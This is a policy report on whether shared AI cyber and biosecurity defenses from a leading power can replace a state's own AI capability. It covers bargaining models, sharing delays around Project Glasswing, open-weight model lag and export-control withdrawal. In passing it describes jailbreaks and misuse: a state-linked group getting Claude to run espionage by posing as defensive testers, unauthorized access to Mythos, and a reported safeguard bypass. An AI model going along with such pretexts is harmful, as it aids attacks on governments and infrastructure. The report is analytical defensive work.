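# Can shared AI defenses replace a country's own AI capability in national security?

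## What is offered in place of a national AI capability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems, and the same two countries control most of the hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

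Several proposals for governing AI would base an agreement on this imbalance. States behind the leader would promise not to develop frontier systems. The leader would keep developing them and, in return, share some of what those systems make possible, especially tools for protecting computer networks and guarding against disease outbreaks. In this report, the provider is the leading power, meaning its government and the companies it can direct. A receiving state builds no frontier AI itself and relies on the provider's help, which is called shared defenses.

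A state might be asked to hold back because of the risks of misuse and accidents, which O'Keefe (2024) raises in *Chips for Peace*. A future model might coach an attacker through the practical laboratory steps that are now an obstacle to making a biological weapon, or a system acting with little supervision might escape its operators' control. Competition makes both more likely, since states racing to be first may accept more risk than is good for everybody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest. It would require every party to stop, including the leaders, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce a superintelligence. Under the milder bargain considered here, the leader continues development and therefore has something to offer the states that hold back.

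A state that limits its own AI capability can still be attacked by others using AI, so defensive help is a natural thing to offer it in return. In 2025 China-linked groups used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure, in what Csernatoni and Pawlak describe as the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that new models would greatly strengthen offensive hacking. The best defensive tools come from the same models. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* reports that the US National Security Agency conducts cyberattacks with Anthropic's Mythos, while the government uses it to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

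Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, expect this to hold more widely. Just as vaccine designers have to work with the pathogen they want to stop, people who build countermeasures to hostile AI will probably have to work with very advanced AI. A state without such AI could take money instead, but money helps little if the provider will not sell its best models. Abecassis and colleagues describe such states as choosing between "dependency" on foreign systems and "weakness" without them, and shared defenses are an attempt to make dependency safe enough to accept.

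### The bargain and its published versions

The most careful analysis of such a deal, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), uses game theory to model two states that each hold a stock of AI knowledge, with the leader some number of units ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to fund research. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. Any discovery may produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and then benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. The states also split the benefit of ordinary knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows.

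Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends permanently and both go back to what they would have done without it, which is often to race.

Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between the two states. A laggard far behind has little chance of winning a race, so it favors the pact, but a leader far ahead has little to fear and may prefer to share nothing. In one worked example, both states cooperate only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1 the laggard would rather race, and at 3 or more the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. High stakes help produce it. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 and nothing else changes, the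 leader refuses to share at any gap.

The Goldilocks effect does not always appear in the model. If ordinary AI knowledge is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without payment. If a laggard's accidents would be harmful enough, the leader will pay to prevent them no matter how far behind the laggard is. If ordinary knowledge is worth too much, no size of gap works. These parameters are not known for real states, so a government cannot use the model to determine which case it is in. Even so, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also treats the incentives to sign as possibly very sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next.

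Stafford and Trager also consider having the leader pay the laggard, which sometimes works. But under a cash deal the gap keeps growing, and in some cases the leader eventually gets so far ahead that it can stop paying without provoking a race. A laggard that expects this will start racing before that point, and a leader that expects the laggard to race will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal collapses. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard keeps up and can always threaten to resume racing.

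This is probably the paper's most important result for shared defenses, and it is not encouraging. In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention that the laggard could instead be compensated by letting it use the technology without learning how it works, for example through an API (a connection over which customers send requests to a model on someone else's computers). They do not model this option. A state that receives answers but no knowledge does not keep up, so its threat to resume racing should fade much as it does under cash payments. The model also leaves out outside attackers, so while it helps assess whether both sides would keep the deal, it does not show whether the laggard would be safe under it.

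Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and the final text added a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. As Stafford and Trager acknowledge, some historians dispute that the United States meant this as a trade, but the promise clearly mattered to the states that were giving up the option of building nuclear weapons.

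Later proposals apply the same idea to AI but differ in how much restraint they require. O'Keefe would have members regulate their frontier AI, keep advanced chips from states that refuse, and share the benefits of frontier AI to compensate members for these burdens. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency that would set safeguards and spread benefits, with chip imports conditional on compliance. Neither scheme requires every member to give up frontier AI. michel (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, comes closer to the pure bargain. The United States might give competitor states narrow models that favor the defender in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development. Allies might get monitored access to unreleased models in return for domestic measures against the spread of weaponized AI.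 Zelikow and colleagues think trading benefits for safeguards is worth considering, but they don't endorse it because governments have not yet worked out their own relations with the companies that control the technology.

These proposals are in tension with Stafford and Trager's model. O'Keefe wants to prevent a state from leaving the agreement and keeping the chips or the AI model. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the laggard keeps what it has learned, which gives the leader a reason to honor the agreement. Terms that stop a receiver from leaving with the technology therefore tend to remove its protection against a provider that defects.

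No existing access scheme tests the bargain, because none was offered in return for giving up frontier development. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations a restricted model so that they could secure their software, and the American offers that Leicht discusses in *Import Imperatives* are exports. These schemes are still good evidence about dependence. Brookings recounts how an American export directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. But the schemes cannot show how a provider would treat a state that had accepted the bargain. The provider might be more reliable because it would have something to lose, or less reliable because the state would have fewer alternatives.

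### What the help consists of

In cybersecurity the central task is finding and fixing flaws in software. A model reads the code, looks for inputs that would make the program misbehave, confirms that an attacker could exploit the result and drafts a repair. The most valuable finds are "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit them in every major operating system and web browser, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Defenders and attackers do the same work up to the repair, and both can use a list of unrepaired flaws, so providers are careful about who sees it.

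A second cyber task is detecting intruders already inside a network by searching login and traffic records for traces of them. Those records come from the receiving state's own networks, so it must either give the provider's model access to them or run a model of its own.

Biosecurity help involves more physical steps. Screening means that companies that make DNA to order check each request against the sequences of dangerous organisms. Surveillance means watching health data for signs that a pathogen is spreading. Countermeasures are tests, drugs and vaccines. AI can speed up their design, but somebody still has to run the trials and manufacture the doses. A national capability adds rather little to screening, because an attacker can order from a company in another country.

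Dennis, Manning and colleagues point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that a provider has its own reasons to share tools like these, since cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders. As a precedent, they cite the tracking data that the United States gives other governments, including China, to help prevent satellite collisions.

A state can receive such help as finished results, as hosted access to a model, or as a model it runs itself. Finished results, such as a software fix, a warning or a vaccine design, require little of the state and can't be withdrawn once delivered, but the provider has chosen which problem to work on. With hosted access, the state can put its own questions to a model on the provider's computers, but the provider can see the questions, limit the answers and end the access. A state that runs a copy of the model on its own hardware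 can keep its data in the country and continue using the copy whatever the provider does. However, it needs the hardware and skilled staff, and the copy becomes outdated unless the provider sends new ones. Providers have the most reason to refuse this last form of help, because a state can't reliably return a model it has copied or unlearn what it has learned from it.

### When shared defenses count as a substitute

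Shared defenses substitute for a country's own AI capability if they keep the country at least as safe as the best capability it could realistically build. They fall short of having the world's best AI under national control, but hardly any state can have that, so the comparison is of little use.

Indigenous capability here means AI that a state can build, run and change without another state's permission, and it comes in degrees. The most a small country can realistically do may be to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on a modest national cluster. A richer country might fund a national company. Abecassis and colleagues expect both options to leave a state behind the frontier, and they consider the national company expensive as well. They think only a partnership of several mid-sized economies would be competitive at a tolerable cost. Because they advocate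 that partnership, they may judge the alternatives somewhat harshly, but they are right to compare the options this way. The answer can also differ by field, since a state might reasonably rely on others for vaccine design but not for the security of its military networks.

Whether shared defenses can replace a national AI capability is a narrower question than whether a state should sign the agreement. A state might accept somewhat weaker defenses because it thinks a world with fewer frontier developers is safer for everyone, or because the provider offers other benefits.

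Shared defenses stop an attack only if the provider has made something that works against that kind of attack, the state's defenders have it in place before the attackers strike, and it still works on the day. To replace a national capability, the help must therefore address the right threats, arrive in time, and continue for as long as it is needed.

A national program can fail the same tests. If shared tools arrive three months late and a national model would trail by a year, the delay is not a reason to prefer the national model. A national program should have its clearest advantage in continuity, although a program that runs on imported chips has only part of that advantage.

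### Allies, neutral states and rivals

The results of the tests will depend on the receiving state's relationship with the provider. An ally shares many of the provider's enemies, so tools built to protect the provider will often suit the ally too, and the provider is worse off if the ally's networks fail. Even so, allies are not guaranteed access. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes European NATO members waiting while Washington decides which of them may use the most cyber-capable models. G7 leaders have discussed access for "trusted partners", which would let them strengthen their defenses against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

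Neutral states have a weaker claim to shared defenses than allies do, and the provider may have no interest in their attackers. In May 2026, according to ORF Middle East, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and did not assume it would always get early access to frontier models.

A rival's likely attackers include the provider itself. If the provider repaired the rival's networks, it would close routes into them that its own agencies might want to use, and the rival would have to wonder which ones it had left open. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing with competitors to raise greater political and security difficulties than other sharing. A rival might value a promise more than any tool. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a promise by the leading state not to deploy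 powerful new offensive capabilities that threaten others, though it treats guarantees that give up a major technological advantage as a lot to ask.

This affects which countries would get an offer at all. In the Goldilocks cases, the leader deals only with a laggard close enough to overtake it, which describes China much better than Singapore or most of NATO. A close rival's restraint is valuable to the leader, but the rival has good reason to distrust the tools it would get in return. Most allies have little reason for such distrust, but their restraint is also of little value to the leader. A provider that helps them will probably do so more to support the alliance or stop attacks from spreading than to secure their restraint.

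## How far shared tools trail the frontier, and when the delay makes a state unsafe

The lag for a shared defensive tool is the time between when a capability first exists at the frontier and when it reaches the receiving state's defenders. Whether the lag does harm depends on how fast attackers get the same capability and how fast the defenders can put it to use. If attackers need six months to get it and the defenders get it after two, the defenders have four months to act before attackers have it.

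### The exposure window

Suppose a new capability, such as finding unknown flaws in operating systems, first exists at the frontier in month 0. Attackers get it in month A. The shared tool reaches the state's defenders in month S, and they need another R months to find and fix the flaws it can reveal, so they finish in month S + R. The exposure window is the time during which attackers have a capability that the state has not yet defended against:

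exposure window = max(0, S + R − A)

If the defenders finish before month A, the window is zero. The numbers below are illustrative and in months.

| Situation | A | S | R | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sharing, attackers behind the frontier | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Slow sharing, attackers behind the frontier | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt sharing, attacker at the frontier | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
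| Immediate sharing, slow repairs | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

If the tool is shared immediately, the defenders finish in month 5, a month before the attackers are ready. If it arrives three months later, they finish in month 8, and attackers have a two-month window. Each further month of delay lengthens that window by a month. The longest safe delay is A − R, where A is the time attackers need to catch up and R is the time repairs take. If R is larger than A, this number is negative, and even a tool shared on the first day comes too late.

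An attacker at the frontier has A = 0, so the window is S + R, which is never zero because repairs always take time. The provider faces such attackers too, and its own window lasts R months even with S = 0. Relying on shared defenses makes a state's window S months longer, and the state could avoid this only by being at the frontier itself.

Replacing S with a national model's lag allows a comparison between that model and shared defenses. A state that runs an open-weight model gets it on the same day as the attackers who download it, so its lag equals A and the window against those attackers is R months. Shared tools do better if they arrive before open-weight models catch up.

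The formula covers a single advance, but more will follow. If a comparable advance comes every five months and each one opens a two-month window, attackers have an opening 40% of the time. If each window lasts five months or more, the state never catches up. However, the formula overstates the risk within each window, because defenders fix flaws one by one and can start with the most dangerous. Much of the risk may be gone well before month S + R.

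### How long countries waited for Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, provides some real values for S. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and about forty more organizations responsible for critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the total at roughly 50. All eleven launch partners are American, and the US National Security Agency also had access.

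Almost everyone outside the United States had to wait. According to ORF Middle East, no foreign company had publicly joined a few weeks after the launch. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* names Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, as the only foreign organization with access. Germany's central bank publicly called for Europe to get the model. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments operator on April 23. Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission that it would need Washington's permission first.

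By late April Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organizations to 120. The White House objected, an unnamed American official told the Wall Street Journal. According to The Next Web's account, the official said that more users meant more risk of misuse, and that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve them without slowing its service to the federal government. The concern about computing power could arise with any hosted tool, because foreign users compete with the provider's home government for the same chips, and in a large wave of attacks everybody would want the model at once.

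On June 2, Anthropic announced that it would give about 150 more organizations access to its Mythos model. That would bring the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic says the new organizations are in more than 15 countries, while Bloomberg Government says 15. Anthropic did not name them, but a person familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times a list of countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats from TechCrunch. The fourteen countries listed are Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Most are American allies, and Singapore is not on the list.

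For organizations in these favored countries, then, S was at least eight weeks. It was probably longer, because each newcomer first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the American export directive of June 2026 then interrupted access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the European Commission was still negotiating for the model in early July, almost three months after the launch. Anthropic also chose organizations rather than states, looking for those whose code many others depend on, so a country's power company might have the model while its ministries did not.

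Other tools were available sooner. On April 23 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders, although The Next Web describes it as weaker than Mythos Preview at finding flaws. The Commission had its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it waited. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. GPT-5.5, a general model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An early version of Mythos Preview also completed it in 3 attempts, and a later version in 6. The Commission may therefore have been closer to the frontier than its long wait suggests.

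Counting from the public launch understates all these delays, because Anthropic had a working model before then. If the attackers are also waiting for the capability, S and A are understated by the same amount and the error cancels out. If an attacker had frontier access from the start, the window is longer than the one calculated from public dates.

### How soon attackers catch up

A differs from one attacker to another. The intelligence agencies of a frontier power may have a capability almost as soon as it exists, and others get it not much later by misusing the provider's own service. In a 2025 espionage campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude by telling it that it was doing defensive security testing (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The model carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations, and a small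 number of the intrusions succeeded. On the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, a few members of a private online forum gained access to it without permission, according to The Next Web. A provider can at least look for such users and cut them off.

Nobody can cut off the users of an open-weight model. An attacker can run it privately and remove its safeguards, so for attackers without a frontier developer's backing, A is roughly the date when a capable open-weight model comes out. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to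 10 months through most of 2025. It did not assume that open models would match the unusually large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a stronger open model, Kimi K3, on July 16 and later published its weights, as TechInformed confirms. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of the model's hacking ability by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached full code execution, the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can hijack the target. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

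In The Last Ones, a test built around a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do, in April. The delay was therefore about four months for an occasional success against a weakly defended network, and longer for full code execution in a browser.

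These comparisons could err in either direction. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the public versions would have been less helpful to attackers. Kimi K3 attempted attacks even with its safeguards on. The estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, and the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

Late-2026 estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly at the short end of AISI's range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of four months. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Kimi model, 93 days behind and another open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. CAISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek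 V4, a Chinese open model from April, was about eight months behind. None of these figures is specific to hacking, and a model can be closer to the frontier in one field than in another.

A plausible A for attackers who rely on open models is therefore between three and eight months, and it is falling. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. An organization that gets the shared tool after two months has five months for repairs if A is seven months, and two if A is four. The Commission waited at least three months, and a body that waits three months has one month less in either case. If A falls to three months, that body gets the shared tool no sooner than its attackers get the open model.

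### How much one generation of models can matter

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* presented results from a much harder simulated network. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy has no planted weakness for the model to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend.

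OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier networks. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

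The release of GPT-5.6, which never got into the network, began in June, according to Axios. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, which always got in, about three months later, on September 3, according to Mathrubhumi. A state whose shared tools were one generation old that autumn could have searched such a network thoroughly, found no way in, and still lost it to an attacker with the newer model. It would also have had little warning. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

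A test that a model either passes or fails can make progress look more sudden than it is. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a range of challenges and finds large but partial gains. On challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. AISI's result also needs qualifying because AISI disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

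Real defenders can do more than search for flaws with a model. They know their own network, and can watch for intruders and disconnect systems that do not need to be online. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the result with such advice, telling organizations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. A state can follow that advice with an old model or none. Zero Energy shows that being a generation behind can remove one layer of protection entirely, which is serious but not the same as having no protection.

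### Fixes that reach everyone, and systems that only the state has

A country does not need access to Mythos Preview to benefit from it. When Microsoft or Linux developers repair a flaw, the update protects every user who installs it, in any country. This is a good reason to think the order of admission to Project Glasswing matters less than the waiting governments feared.

Anthropic chose its partners with this in mind. It estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and many maintain software that governments and companies elsewhere rely on. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched over a thousand in a month (Martin,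 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

For common software, the state only has to install the vendor's update. If the vendor publishes a fix in month 3 and installation takes a month, the state is safe from that flaw in month 4 without ever having had the tool. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not updated. AI makes that comparison faster. Once a fix is public, the state's safety depends mainly on how quickly it installs the fix, and getting access to a frontier model a few months earlier or later makes little difference.

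No foreign vendor will repair code that only the state uses. Tax systems, benefit registers and military logistics programs often contain such code, some of it decades old. Even standard software can be set up badly. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives two examples from the NCSC, a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs. Such mistakes might once have gone unnoticed for years, but AI can now find them in minutes. To find these weaknesses before attackers do, somebody has to run a capable model on the state's own code and networks. S counts in full for these systems, which are often the ones a government most wants to protect.

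A state may not need the best model to find flaws in its code. After the launch of Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of its discoveries. However, Anthropic had already announced the flaw, and recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large body of code. Fort's result still suggests that a state could clean up much of its own code with models anyone can get, and save its scarce time with the frontier tool for what those models miss.

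### Using the time before a capability spreads

In the formula, finishing repairs a month sooner helps as much as getting access a month earlier, and repairs may now be the bigger problem. Anthropic describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, but gives no figure for how long this takes. Woodward and Rogoyski also think frontier models may be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

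AI speeds up repairs less than it speeds up attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that mistakes harm defenders more. An attacker loses little if an unreliable AI agent crashes somebody else's server, but a hospital that lets such an agent change its systems could harm its own patients.

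*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, understaff their security teams and install patches late. Murphy and Stone accept that AI may greatly help well-equipped companies, for instance by proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended, but they think most companies are nowhere near this. Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble for a firm that was not worth an attacker's time. It is less reasonable now because AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so more attackers try more often. AI also lets them turn a flaw into a working attack sooner. Murphy and Stone conclude that trailing-edge organizations will need to become faster than today's best defenders.

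The argument is about companies, but it also applies to public bodies. A country's central bank might finish its repairs in three weeks while a small water utility takes two years, and the country's exposure depends on both. When an attack costs $168, being small and obscure protects the utility very little. A better model in the defense ministry doesn't help the utility unless somebody also pays for staff and new equipment.

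Britain's experience fits this account. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined publicly available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. Against attacks like these, late access to frontier tools would have done a state little harm, far less than neglecting those precautions. That could change if attackers had something like GPT-6 Astra.

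In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that a new AI capability is expensive at first and then gets cheaper until almost anyone can have it. Toner calls the period before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to strengthen society's defenses, because attempts to stop the capability from spreading will not work for long. AISI also treats the lag between open models and the best closed ones as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare.

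The buffer is A months long, but a receiving state has the tool for only A − S of them. A provider that takes five months to share a capability that spreads in six leaves its partner one month. Before the tool arrives, a state that knows from tests at the frontier what is coming can replace old systems, train staff and practice restoring its networks from backups, all of which shorten R. In the table's example of slow sharing, the window lasts two months. If preparation cuts repairs from three months to one, the window closes, even though the tool arrives no sooner. A provider could therefore help a good deal by sharing its test results early, even when it wants to hold back the model.

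The argument is weaker if attackers catch up faster than any organization can make repairs, a worry some readers raised in reply to Toner's essay. The shrinking lag of open models suggests they may. A state whose enemy is at the frontier never had the buffer.

In biosecurity, R is especially hard to shorten because it includes trials and manufacturing. If trials and manufacturing take twelve months and an attacker needs six to get the capability and prepare a pathogen, the state is vulnerable for six months even when the provider shares its model immediately, and for eight months when the model comes two months late. Toner's recommendations for pandemics include medicines that work against many pathogens and facilities that can quickly scale up production. A state could start on both before it receives any shared model. In this example, they would help more than earlier access to the model,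 which could save at most two months.

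## How access can be withdrawn, and what is left when it is

Even a tool that arrives on time protects a state only while the state can use it. Withdrawal here means that the provider's government or companies end, suspend or narrow access, whether through a ban or a price rise that shuts out a small agency. Withdrawal is mainly a problem for hosted access.

### Routes to withdrawal

Export control is the most abrupt way to withdraw access. The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a license before supplying a named product to foreigners. The letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation, and the department had used one to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) before June 2026, when the department applied export controls to a running AI model for the first time.

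It is doubtful that the law allows this. A person abroad who prompts a model receives an answer, not the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The government could reply that users might collect enough answers from a model to train an imitation of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument weak, because existing rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But a good legal case is of limited use to a foreign government in an emergency, because the company has to obey the letter at once and a court may take months.

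Informal pressure may leave no order to challenge. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a White House request that OpenAI give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before a wider release. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. A White House official replied that participation was "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Even if participation is formally voluntary, a company that can expect an export control letter after refusing has a strong reason to agree.

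Companies also restrict access for their own reasons. Anthropic had planned to remove its Claude Fable 5 model from subscriptions and sell it only by usage, because it was worried about computing capacity. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive subscriptions, with limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices can also fall, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices a fifth lower than the previous version's. A defense ministry can probably pay whatever the company charges, but a municipal water utility may not be able to.

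A shortage of computing power can reduce access without anybody deciding to exclude a particular state. Concern about such a shortage was one of the White House's reasons for opposing the expansion of Glasswing in April. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials including David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the president, believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The company denied this and told Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint". Its later worries about Fable 5 suggest that spare capacity was limited, but they do not quite contradict that statement, since supplying seventy organizations takes much less computing power than supplying millions of subscribers.

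### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

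Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had some reason to take the report seriously. Rozenshtein sets out the government's position as Sacks described it after leaving his White House post. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when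 Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. The company had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if this justified a recall, no company could release a new model, because probably none can be made immune to jailbreaks. It later gave other models the same task, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

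Anthropic was defending its own product, but its account has some support from officials involved in the episode. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of them later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Officials may also have issued the order because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press, though this comes from a single source.

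Access returned in stages. On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organizations that regained access were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on Mythos access for Glasswing's other partners, including the foreign ones.

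Fable 5 was also somewhat less useful for defense when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging, and these go to Opus 4.8 instead. Defenders are likely to run into such blocks fairly often because their requests look much like an attacker's.

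Several European politicians called the episode a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the evidence does not support this. The US government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, and seemed content when Americans lost them too. It probably singled out foreigners only because export law restricts access by foreigners, and no other law gave it a quick, clear way to shut down a model inside the United States.

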